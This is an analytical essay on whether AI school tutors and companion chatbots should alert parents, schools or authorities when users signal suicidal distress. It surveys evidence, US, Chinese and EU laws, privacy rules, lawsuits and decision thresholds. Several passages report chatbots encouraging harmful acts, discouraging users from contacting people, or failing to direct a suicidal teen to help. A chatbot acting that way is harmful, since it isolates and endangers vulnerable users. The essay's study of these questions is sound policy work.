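Finding out whether lost disclosures lead to deaths is much harder. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) tried to do this using the laws that followed *Tarasoff*, the Californian ruling on therapists whose patients threaten other people. American states adopted these laws at different times, so Edwards could compare each state's homicide rate before and after adoption while allowing for national trends. Laws requiring therapists to warn someone raised homicides by about 5%.

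An earlier version in Edwards's dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), covers 1981 to 2003 and finds no significant effect from laws that allowed but did not require therapists to give a warning. The mandatory laws had almost no relationship with car theft, larceny or robbery, which makes it less likely that they just coincided with a general rise in crime.

Edwards suggests that some patients hid violent thoughts or avoided therapy, and so never got treatment that might have prevented a killing. Therapists may also have turned dangerous patients away. The study can't separate these explanations. In one survey Edwards cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. But the laws exposed therapists to lawsuits, which Edwards concedes gave them a motive to exaggerate the damage.

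The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. Edwards cites an estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share is similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. Edwards replies that the laws also affect people who would have sought treatment without them, which makes the relevant group larger, but a 5% rise in all homicides is still surprisingly large. Another reason for doubt is that many states adopted their laws in the 1980s, while crack cocaine was spreading, and Edwards had only rough measures of its use.

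Another problem is deciding which states had a mandatory law. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, point out that Edwards counted 33 states and an earlier review counted 27. Edwards included states such as Alabama and Georgia, whose courts had only indicated they would impose the duty in a suitable case. This problem is probably less serious, because the results were similar when Edwards estimated the effect of those states' rulings separately.

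*Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws and no effect among adults. Weaker confidentiality may discourage teenagers more than adults. But the laws are about threats to other people, so it isn't obvious why they would silence a teenager who threatened only herself.

A later study suggests that a legal duty can do harm even if patients keep talking. Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018), in *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, found 9.3% more suicides in states where psychiatrists, but not other doctors, could be liable for a patient's suicide. They think psychiatrists responded by avoiding high-risk patients. Liability for other doctors, who can't choose their patients so easily, was associated with 10.7% fewer suicides. An AI company could avoid high-risk users even more easily by making its chatbot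 end any conversation that mentions suicide.

### Why people in distress choose a chatbot

The respondents in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues were closer to the people an alert is meant for. The researchers read Reddit posts about using AI during mental distress and based their survey questions on the themes they found. Of the 202 respondents, 51.5% had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

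Respondents could choose several reasons for turning to AI.

| Reason | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the concern was serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
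| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

The last reason is the closest to a fear of being reported. One respondent worried that if a hospital admitted them, nobody would watch their husband, who has Alzheimer's. But such fears were seldom the main reason. When respondents picked their most important reason, 49.0% chose one to do with other people, such as being a burden, and only 5.9% chose distrust or fear of professionals and the mental health system.

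This is some evidence that an alert rule would not stop most users from talking. But an alert would worry a friend or relative, which 62.4% of these people were trying to avoid. Trusted Contact at least lets users choose that person in advance.

The respondents disagreed sharply about whether a suicidal user should be connected to a human immediately, and those at higher risk had a weaker preference for replies that offered crisis resources or a handover. On a scale from -3 to 3, the preference score among people with at least two markers of risk was 0.07, so on average they were close to indifferent rather than opposed.

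These rankings concern a hypothetical message, so they can't show which reply would keep anyone safe or what the respondents would do in a crisis. The option of a human connection also didn't specify who the human would be, and someone who would welcome a counsellor might dread a call from their mother or a visit from the police.

### Pupils who know that software is watching

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that campaigns on digital rights, has surveyed American pupils directly about monitoring. In CDT's *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021), six in ten pupils who said their school used monitoring software agreed that they held back their true thoughts or ideas because of it. Eighty percent said they were more careful about what they searched for. In CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), about half of pupils weren't comfortable expressing their true thoughts and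 feelings online when they knew they were being monitored. The figure was more than six in ten among pupils with a learning difference or physical disability.

These figures don't show that half of pupils in distress say nothing. "True thoughts" include rude jokes and opinions about teachers, and the surveys didn't compare what monitored and unmonitored pupils wrote. A pupil who avoids searching for something embarrassing may still tell a tutor that she wants to die.

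The pupils' caution is often sensible, though. In the 2022 survey, 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring software said it had flagged pupils for disciplinary action, and only 54% said it had led to a referral to a counsellor or similar adult. Thirteen percent of pupils said monitoring had revealed their own or an acquaintance's sexual orientation or gender identity without consent, so a gay pupil who is miserable about coming out has a particularly good reason not to write about it on a school laptop.

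Even so, many pupils confide in AI. *CDT survey research finds use of AI in K-12 schools*, from the Center for Democracy & Technology, reports that 42% of pupils said they or a friend had used AI for mental health support in the 2024–25 school year. The survey covered 1,030 pupils in grades 9 to 12, according to K-12 Dive. Of those who had talked to AI for personal reasons, 31% had used a device or software from their school, according to Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025). Some may not have realised the school could be watching, and the survey can't show how many others kept quiet.

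Pupils who are put off may talk about their distress elsewhere. If Beth has her own phone, she can finish her equations on the school's tutor and tell a companion app how she feels. A pupil with only a school laptop can't, and O'Daffer and colleagues conclude that such pupils face heavier surveillance. In either case, the school would see fewer signs of distress and might mistake the fall for an improvement in its pupils' mental health.

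### Telling people the limits and hoping they still talk

Supporters of alerts reply that people often speak even when they know a conversation isn't fully private. Therapists are supposed to explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, and people still go to therapy. One therapist in Tang's study does this with all her patients. A youth organisation member quoted in *Community Stakeholders' Perspectives on Recruiting Young Adolescents* recommends telling young people that some of what they say may lead to more questions and to steps to protect them.

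This is a good reply, but practice is less consistent than it suggests. *A Matter of Trust* cites research by Zucker and colleagues in which most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider. Some of them may be speaking freely only because nobody has told them the limits of confidentiality. Most of Varadarajan's respondents were in treatment but still took some of their troubles to a chatbot.

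How a warning is given may matter as much as the rule. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists reported that warnings they had discussed with the patient beforehand either helped the relationship or made no difference, while surprise warnings damaged it. Those were the therapists' own accounts, but young people in *A qualitative study exploring youth’s experiences* of mental health services similarly said they felt relieved and safe when staff kept their confidence and asked before sharing anything with a caregiver. Beth's tutor could tell her in plain words which remarks it passes on, and tell her again before it sends an alert.

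Users seem to want openness about the limits of privacy. Varadarajan's respondents rated its importance at 4.34 out of 5, above emotional warmth at 3.99. Ford and colleagues called for research into wording that explains the limits without putting teenagers off, and AI companies could test such wording on far more people than a clinic could.

Supporters also argue that what people in a crisis want may not be what is good for them. Someone who is determined to die may refuse every offer of help, then be grateful a month later that someone helped anyway. Varadarajan's survey gives this argument some support. Of the respondents with active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 66.7% said a chatbot had encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 44.1% of those without such thoughts. It could therefore be a mistake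 to leave the people at highest risk alone with a chatbot because they don't much want a handover.

But a company can override someone's wishes only after learning that they are in danger, so the rule can't protect them if it stops them from speaking. Suggesting that they talk to someone they already trust may be a less frightening first step. In the same survey, people whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted, while suggesting professional or crisis support made no detectable difference. People with supportive friends may have got that suggestion more often, so the suggestion may not explain the difference.

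### The experiment that is missing from this evidence

None of these studies compares what people tell a chatbot with and without an announced alert rule. A trial that follows only flagged pupils would miss any drop in disclosure, because pupils who keep quiet are not flagged.

A better design would assign whole schools at random, since pupils talk to one another. Every school would use the same tutor, which would alert staff when a pupil said she was about to kill herself. The opening notice would have to describe truthfully what the tutor passes on. In half the schools, it would say that the tutor passes on only immediate danger, and in the others, that the tutor may pass on any sign of distress.

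Researchers would count the pupils who wrote something worrying and have clinicians read a sample of conversations that the software hadn't flagged, in case pupils switched from plain statements to hints. They would also need an anonymous questionnaire about distress to tell whether pupils were keeping quiet or their mental health had improved. If 2% of pupils normally wrote something worrying each term, the trial would need about 5,800 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a third. It would need somewhat more than that because pupils at the same school tend to be alike.

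A third group of schools could use the broader rule but have the tutor warn each pupil before sending an alert and ask which staff member she would like to hear from. If those pupils wrote as much as the pupils under the narrow rule, schools could lower the threshold without losing the disclosures they most need.

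## What the law requires and where privacy law sets limits

American chatbot laws require many companies to refer a suicidal user to a crisis service, but the main ones in force let the company decide whether to tell anyone else. Since July 2026, China has required providers of emotional companions to alert a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is clearly in danger. Privacy law generally allows such alerts but restricts what they contain, who reads them and how long anyone keeps them.

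### California and New York require a referral

California's first companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it may well include a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The law exempts customer service bots, simple voice assistants and video game characters that can't discuss mental health.

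A company may let a covered chatbot talk to users only if the company has a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. That number won't show how many of those users were in danger or how many called the service. Unnecessary referrals, such as offering a hotline to someone "dying of embarrassment," would also raise the total.

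New York's law, in force since November 2025, is narrower. It covers only AI companions, which the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes as systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), a companion must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to help.

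Beth's maths tutor would almost certainly fall outside New York's definition, since it doesn't ask how she feels. California's is harder to apply because it depends on whether the tutor meets a user's social needs. A tutor that only marks equations doesn't, but one that remembers her birthday and asks about her weekend might. Even if the tutor is covered, a remark that nobody would notice if she were gone may not count as expressing suicidal thoughts.

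### When California parents must hear

In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Its main duties start in July 2027. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A summary from the bill's author on the California State Senate website gives a similar impression.

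The statute, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline, or both. A company could therefore choose the helpline every time and never alert a parent before any harm occurs.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk. The final law raised the threshold and added the alternative to notifying a parent. It also addresses the risk of a violent parent, which OpenAI's and Meta's public descriptions of their alerts do not mention. A company that chooses to notify a parent must do so only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child that it is doing so. Children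 with linked accounts must also be told beforehand that a parent may be notified.

The duty is stricter once a child has died or seriously self-harmed. If a company knows this from the child's conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable, whether or not the accounts are linked, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This is a true duty to tell a third party, but it applies too late to prevent the first injury. It also lacks the explicit exception for a dangerous parent. A company might argue that notifying such a parent isn't "practicable", though that word usually means possible rather than wise.

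Adam's Law uses the same definition of a companion as the earlier law. It exempts universities' chatbots for educational settings but has no similar exemption for schools, which suggests that legislators thought a study tool could count as a companion.

### Other states, Congress and China

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the state laws passed before Adam's Law. New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in force by September, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Five, including Colorado's, cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for certain business and other narrow uses, so they could apply to an ordinary AI tutor more easily than New York's does.

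Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require "escalation procedures" for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis. A company might satisfy this requirement with a human reviewer or a more urgent message, without alerting anyone outside the company. In Oregon, the AI itself must provide "additional intervention", based on clinical practice, if a user remains suicidal after receiving crisis resources. Tobey and colleagues mention no duty to alert a relative or the police in any of the 12.

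More laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. California's proposed PAUSE Act would require a system for responding to "credible crisis expressions", according to a State Assembly analysis. But *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to exempt some of their key products from such laws, and a strict duty would achieve little if it didn't cover the chatbot that teenagers use most.

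As introduced, the CHAT Act, a 2025 federal bill, would require companies to tell a parent immediately about any conversation in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts. That threshold is much lower than California's, which is a "credible and imminent" threat, so parents would hear about many passing thoughts as well as some plans. The GUARD Act, another federal bill from 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors.

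China's measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that users must supply necessary details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. The full text, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires the provider to intervene and promptly contact that person when a user clearly shows a life-threatening state. Major financial loss also triggers the duty. The arrangement resembles Trusted Contact, except that users can't simply decline it and the provider must use the contact in a crisis.

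The Chinese draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm, but the final text doesn't include that specific requirement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites the scholar Jeremy Daum's worry that a stranger suddenly appearing in a seemingly private chat could make things worse. Learning services without continuing emotional interaction are exempt, so the duty wouldn't apply to a tutor like Beth's.

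| Law | Products | Trigger | Must anyone besides the user hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | Companions that remember users and ask about feelings | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | No |
| California, since January 2026 | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | No |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | The same chatbots, if children may use them | Credible and imminent threat | No, if the company connects the child to a helpline |
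| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | The same chatbots, if children may use them | Known death or serious self-harm | A parent, where practicable |
| China, since July 2026 | Services offering continuing emotional interaction | Clear danger to life, or major financial loss | A guardian or emergency contact |

### When a guess counts as health data

Data protection law in Britain and the European Union gives extra protection to information about someone's health, including mental health. This covers diagnoses and can cover predictions. Under the British regulator's guidance, an inference about health is sensitive when an organisation draws it deliberately or intends to treat the person differently because of it, even if the inference is uncertain. A label marking Beth as possibly suicidal would therefore need this protection even if she had only fallen out with her friends.

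An organisation needs a legal basis to handle personal data, and it must meet a further condition if the data is about health. A school's legal basis is usually its public task of educating and looking after pupils. For health data, the safeguarding condition in Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 allows an organisation to use the data without consent when this is necessary to protect a child, or an adult at risk, from neglect or harm, or to protect their wellbeing.

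The organisation must also have a good reason for proceeding without consent. The person may be unable to give it, the organisation may have no reasonable way to obtain it, or asking may undermine the protection. The use must serve a substantial public interest, and the organisation needs a written policy on how it handles such data. If Beth writes that her father hits her, her school can rely on this condition to tell the safeguarding lead. The school would find it harder to justify a permanent mood score for every pupil in her year.

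The condition is a poor fit for many adults on companion apps. An adult is "at risk" only if they need care and support and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. A suicidal office worker may not meet that test. Another condition allows the use of health data to save a life, but only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Getting explicit consent in advance, as Trusted Contact does, avoids much of this uncertainty.

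Under the British children's code, an online service that lets a parent monitor a child's activity must give the child an obvious sign that monitoring is happening. A sentence in terms and conditions accepted by the parent isn't enough. The code doesn't require a separate warning before each alert, and it may not apply to a tutor that a supplier runs purely on a school's instructions. Even then, general data protection law requires the school to explain how it uses pupils' data.

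### Pupil records in the United States

American law has no single equivalent. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects pupil records kept by federally funded schools or by companies acting for them. Schools usually need a parent's written consent to disclose these records, but they can share them with staff who have a legitimate educational interest. A supplier can count as staff if it does work the school would otherwise do itself and the school controls how the supplier uses the records.

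FERPA's emergency exception lets a school share a pupil's information with anyone who needs it to protect the pupil or others. The school must identify an "articulable and significant threat", meaning a serious danger that it can explain, and must record the threat and who received the information. An explicit statement from Beth that she will kill herself tonight would easily meet that standard. Her first remark might not, though a teacher could still discuss it with the school counsellor under the staff exception.

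FERPA creates a different problem when the danger is at home, because parents generally have the right to inspect their child's education records. The law presumes that both parents have this right unless a court order or other legal document removes it. If an alert about Beth became part of her record at an American school, the father she had accused could ask to read it. British law can let a school withhold information from a parent if it concerns child abuse or if its release could cause serious harm. An American school needs advice on state child protection rules before it copies an alert into the general file.

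The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services that are aimed at children under 13 or know that a user is under 13. These services usually need a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information, although schools can often consent to educational uses. A narrow safety exception lets a service collect the names and contact details of a child and parent without consent, but only to protect the child, and it doesn't cover the conversation itself. COPPA doesn't protect Beth because she is 13.

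Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act protects health information that software infers from other data, and generally requires one consent to collect that information and another to share it. A 1986 federal law lets communications providers give the contents of messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency puts someone in danger of death or serious injury. How that law applies to chatbots is less certain than how it applies to email, because the company's own software writes half of a chatbot conversation.

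### Europe bans reading emotions from faces, but not from sentences

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its wording looks broad enough to cover software that checks Beth's messages for signs of despair, but the European Commission interprets the ban more narrowly in its guidelines.

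The Act elsewhere defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which comes from someone's body or behaviour, and the Commission applies the same limit to the ban. On that reading, the ban covers inferring emotion from a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing, but not from the words of a written text. A tutor in a French school could flag the sentence Beth typed, but couldn't infer her mood from how hesitantly she typed it unless an exception applied.

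The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. According to the guidelines, medical reasons mean things like therapy, and safety means protecting life and health. Neither covers monitoring general wellbeing. The Commission specifically says that a system for detecting depression in schools would remain banned, so a supplier can't justify monitoring every pupil by webcam as suicide prevention.

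This is odd, since a typed confession may reveal far more than a frown. But Beth chose to write her sentence, whereas she can't easily avoid showing her face. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's highest court could disagree. Data protection law still covers text that falls outside the ban.

### What went wrong with two monitoring systems

In October 2014 Samaritans released a free app called Samaritans Radar. It scanned posts by everyone a subscriber followed on Twitter and emailed the subscriber if it found phrases such as "hate myself". The people it scanned hadn't agreed to this and weren't told about it. The charity defended the app by saying the posts were already public.

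Critics replied that someone can post in public without inviting software to assess their mental health. A bully could also subscribe and learn when a victim was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app nine days after launch and later closed it permanently. The app had asked permission from the person who would receive the alert, whereas Trusted Contact asks the person the alert is about.

The failure in Vancouver, Washington, was in how pupils' documents were stored. When Bryan and Lurye asked the school district for records about Gaggle's monitoring, the district mistakenly released almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents. Gaggle's screenshots had no password, so anyone with a link could open them. Pupils had written about suicide, abuse and eating disorders, and some documents could have revealed that a pupil was gay or transgender. Gaggle later restricted access to screenshots older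 than 72 hours.

An open link is useful because a headteacher woken at midnight may not remember a password, but the link doesn't need to work for months. The district also didn't need to keep every poem that Gaggle had wrongly flagged as an emergency.

These cases and the data protection rules point to much the same limits. The school should use an alert only to get Beth help, so staff who open one shouldn't pass it to whoever handles detentions. The supplier shouldn't use the alert for advertising or to train a model.

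The safeguarding lead needs Beth's exact sentence and perhaps the few lines around it, because a warning alone would leave her guessing what Beth said. She doesn't need a whole term of conversations. A parent or friend can usually do with less, and the companies' alerts to them don't include transcripts. Only the lead and a deputy should be able to open the record, and the system should log when they do.

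How long a school should keep an alert depends on what the lead finds. She could delete an alert about an essay within weeks, but a report of violence belongs in a protected child protection file that the school may need for years. Adam's Law requires companies to keep some conversations for at least three years, which helps families and courts but also increases the amount of data that could be leaked. A company could comply and limit that risk by keeping everyday staff from accessing those conversations and deleting ordinary false alarms.

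Beth should know before she types anything that the tutor may alert the school. She should also be told when it does, unless telling her would put someone in danger. If it misread her, she needs a way to correct the record. The original sentence can stay, but a note beside it should say that the lead spoke to her and found no suicidal thoughts. Anyone who received the first alert should receive the correction.

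### Lawsuits for saying nothing and for saying too much

Companies face claims for failing to act. Under California's first companion law, an injured person can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Adam's Law lets an injured child, or a parent on the child's behalf, sue over failures such as a missing crisis protocol. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. China caps fines at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, even when someone is harmed.

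In the best-known early lawsuit, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. Her case didn't depend on any of these laws. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas.

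One of the Colorado families was Juliana's. McQue reports that she started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Her parents alleged in their lawsuit that the chatbot had neither directed her to help nor told anyone about her plans. Because the families' cases settled, no jury decided whether a company should have told someone.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that its software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and they asked the court to order OpenAI to alert parents when children express suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility that November and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both figures could be right, in which case the company's systems repeatedly detected that he was in danger but left him to contact help himself.

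A company can also face a claim for alerting the wrong person. British and European regulators can impose large fines for misusing health data, and people can claim compensation for distress. In the United States, pupils can't sue under FERPA, so they have to sue on other grounds. Pupils in Lawrence, Kansas, sued their district over Gaggle's searches, and the parents of the Tennessee girl arrested over a joke sued her school system. Adam's Law itself lists a highly offensive intrusion on privacy among the harms that companies must assess.

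Under Adam's Law, a chatbot company that mistakenly alerts a parent has no legal protection like that of mandated reporters. Financial incentives probably still favour alerting, because a child's death can lead to a large claim, while the harm from a needless alert is often small and hard to prove. A company can instead use the helpline option to meet its duty to an imminently suicidal child without deciding whether it is safe to tell her father, but then nobody who knows her will learn of the danger unless she calls.

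## Which duties and thresholds suit school tutors and companions

An AI school tutor should alert someone at weaker signs of distress than a companion app should. If the school has a trained adult who can talk to the student privately, a mistaken alert does little harm. Companies that run companion apps rarely have anyone like that, so their chatbots have to do more within the conversation and alert someone only when the signs are stronger.

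### How sure to be before acting

Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out how likely the disease must be before treatment makes sense, and the same reasoning applies to Beth.

Let p be the chance that Beth is in trouble. If the school acts, it may raise a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing, it may miss a true case, so the expected cost is p × the cost of a missed case. Acting is better when:

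**p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)**

If missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. A school with that threshold accepts up to four false alarms for each true case.

The weights in this table are invented, and only their ratio matters. The weight for a missed case counts only the harm that the action would have prevented and a milder action would not.

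| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed case | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Beth kindly whether she is safe | 1 | 24 | 4% |
| Alert the safeguarding lead | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Send the police to her home | 400 | 100 | 80% |

The threshold for asking Beth a kind question is low because she can shrug it off. It is very high for contacting the police, because a needless visit can do serious harm and somebody else could usually reach her.

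The second reason sometimes doesn't apply. Suppose Beth writes that she will kill herself tonight, and neither the school nor her parents answer the phone. The police may then be the only people who can prevent her death. If the harm assigned to a missed case rises from 100 to 20,000, the threshold falls from 80% to about 2%. Calling the police can therefore be right even if most such calls prove unnecessary, but only after the school has tried everyone who could help more gently.

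No study can determine how much weight these harms should get. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a term for how much the decision-maker minds the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease. A frightened parent and a transgender teenager who distrusts the police would choose very different values for that term. In practice, the company chooses one value for both, usually without publishing it.

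Djulbegovic and colleagues also consider cases in which the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, as when a company tries to prevent a suicide. The threshold is then the harm of the treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. If an action works half as often, the risk has to be twice as high to justify it. This weakens the case for alerts that don't lead to help, and many alerts may not, since so few of the flagged pupils in SEYLE reached treatment.

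Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without further tests above the higher one. Beth's remark about nobody noticing if she were gone probably falls between the two thresholds, and the simplest test is to ask her what she meant.

### Responding to what is already there

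The threshold rule requires a probability, and nobody can estimate the probability of suicide well. Teismann and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians stop trying to predict suicide and respond to the patient's present state. Two of the methods they describe suit an AI assistant particularly well.

In a severity-based assessment, the clinician asks how often the person has suicidal thoughts, how strong the thoughts are, whether the person can control them, and whether they intend to act or have a plan. The clinician also asks whether things have recently got worse and how close the person is to acting. More severe answers lead to a stronger response. If Beth says she has a plan for tonight, the school can respond to the plan and its timing without estimating how likely she is to die.

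The justification is a precautionary argument that Teismann and colleagues take from the psychologist Joseph Obegi. If a threat is plausible and serious but nobody can meaningfully quantify it, the decision to act rests on a value judgement that doing nothing is unacceptable when someone's life may be at stake. Doctors treat chest pain similarly, responding to how serious it looks before they know which patients would die.

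This is a good argument for a phone call to the safeguarding lead but a weaker one for forcing someone into hospital, because precaution also applies to the serious, hard-to-quantify harm that forced admission can cause. Teismann and colleagues admit much of this. Severity is a poor guide to who will die, so coercion based on it raises much the same ethical problems as coercion based on a risk score.

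In a needs-based assessment, the assessor starts by asking what led to the crisis, what keeps it going, and what would help the person feel safer. In one version, the assessor simply invites patients to tell the story of the crisis, which takes about ten minutes. In an early study, suicidal thoughts fell more after this kind of interview than after a standard risk assessment. A severity score would not show whether Beth needs to sit with different people at lunch or needs someone to stop her father from hitting her.

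Teismann and colleagues concede that a needs-based assessment gives no rule for when to act or for whom. An assessment of severity can show that someone needs help urgently, but not what is driving them towards suicide. It makes sense to decide how quickly to respond based on severity, and who should respond and how based on the person's needs. When the mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast replaced risk grading with a combination of the two, 35% fewer patients came back after another suicide attempt. That is encouraging, although other changes at the service could explain some of the fall.

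Another approach would allow coercion only when patients cannot make their own decisions. The clinician checks whether they understand their situation, see how it applies to them, can reason about their options and can express a choice. This approach respects adults who refuse help, but hopelessness and extreme pain can distort people's reasoning while leaving them articulate. That is hard for a reviewer to judge from a transcript alone, and easier for a counsellor who is talking to the user.

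An AI model should not choose the response alone either. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of older models, describes a test in which GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every veteran, whether the case was urgent or mild. Newer models may do better, but a company need not rely on that if it decides in advance which signs lead to which actions.

### A tutor with 10,000 pupils

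The inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose 10,000 pupils use an AI tutor, and 2%, or 200, are in serious distress during a 13-week term. The software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 160 of the 200, along with 490 of the other 9,800. A human reviewer then checks every flag and is right 90% of the time.

| | Software alone | With a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
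| True alerts | 160 | 144 |
| False alarms | 490 | 49 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 56 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 25% | 75% |

If the pupils attend ten schools of equal size, each safeguarding lead receives about five alerts a week from the software alone, or one or two with the reviewer. Many schools can manage five a week, and a quarter of those alerts are right, which is just above the 20% threshold. A school could reasonably do without the reviewer if its lead has time to review the alerts.

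The reviewer removes 441 false alarms but also discards 16 true cases, or about 28 false alarms removed for each true case missed. That is a good trade if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, but a terrible one when a pupil has written that she will kill herself tonight, because missing her case would be thousands of times worse than making an unnecessary phone call. Explicit statements of immediate danger should go straight to the person on call, and a reviewer should be able to add information but not stop the alert.

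The 90% is probably too high, since the reviewer only rereads what the software has already checked. The 25% is also an average, which might combine plain disclosures, where an alert is nearly always right, with bleak jokes, where it almost never is. The threshold applies to each alert, so the tutor should pass on the disclosures and ask the student about the jokes.

### A companion with a million users

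Now suppose a companion app has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are in danger. That percentage is illustrative, though it matches OpenAI's estimate for weekly ChatGPT users. The software again has a sensitivity of 80%, but its specificity is now 99%.

The companion's software flags 1,200 people who are in danger and 9,985 who aren't, so only 11% of its flags are right. It makes far fewer mistakes per user than the tutor's software, but its flags are less reliable because so few of its users are in danger. If its specificity were 95%, like the tutor's, it would raise almost 50,000 false alarms a week.

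If reviewers spent ten minutes on each flag, the company would need about 50 full-time reviewers. If they were right 90% of the time, they would pass on 1,080 true cases and about 1,000 false ones. Just over half of the alerts would be right, which meets the 20% threshold for messaging a friend but falls well short of the 80% threshold for alerting the police.

A company therefore needs more evidence at each successive step. OpenAI already does this for threats of violence, where only a limited subset of the cases staff review gets a deeper investigation. For suicide, the most useful extra evidence would often come from a counsellor who joins the conversation and asks the user about suicidal thoughts.

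### What a school has and a companion company lacks

Numbers are only part of the difference between the two settings.

| | School tutor | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Mostly children whose ages the school knows | Adults and some teenagers, who may give a false age |
| Identity | The school has a name and home address | The company may have only a nickname and an email address |
| Responsible adult | A safeguarding lead, as well as parents | Often nobody, unless the user has named or linked someone |
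| Hours of cover | School hours, unless the school pays for someone on call | The app is open all night, whether or not reviewers are working |
| Intimacy | Low, because the work is about schoolwork | High, because personal talk is what users come for |
| Commercial incentive | The supplier fears the blame for a missed child | The company may earn more when users keep talking |

A bleak remark is weaker evidence of distress in a companion chat than in the middle of an algebra problem, because companion users often complain about their lives. However, the companion may have months of earlier conversations to compare the remark with. The intimacy of these chats also creates a problem, because users can become too attached to the companion. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and the share is presumably higher on apps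 that people use for companionship.

Tutor suppliers have an incentive to flag too much, because a supplier that flags everything can claim to have warned the school, however many of the flags are wrong. Companion companies have the opposite incentive, because they lose some of a user's attention each time they send that user to a friend or counsellor. Schools should therefore ask tutor suppliers above all for their false alarm rates, and regulators should ask companion companies how many cases they miss.

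### A scheme for school tutors

There is no agreed standard set of steps for either school tutors or companions. The closest thing to a checklist is the scoring guide in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. It covers what a chatbot should do in the conversation (notice a possible risk, check it, guide the user to human care, stay supportive and respect the limits of AI), but not who else should be told about the risk.

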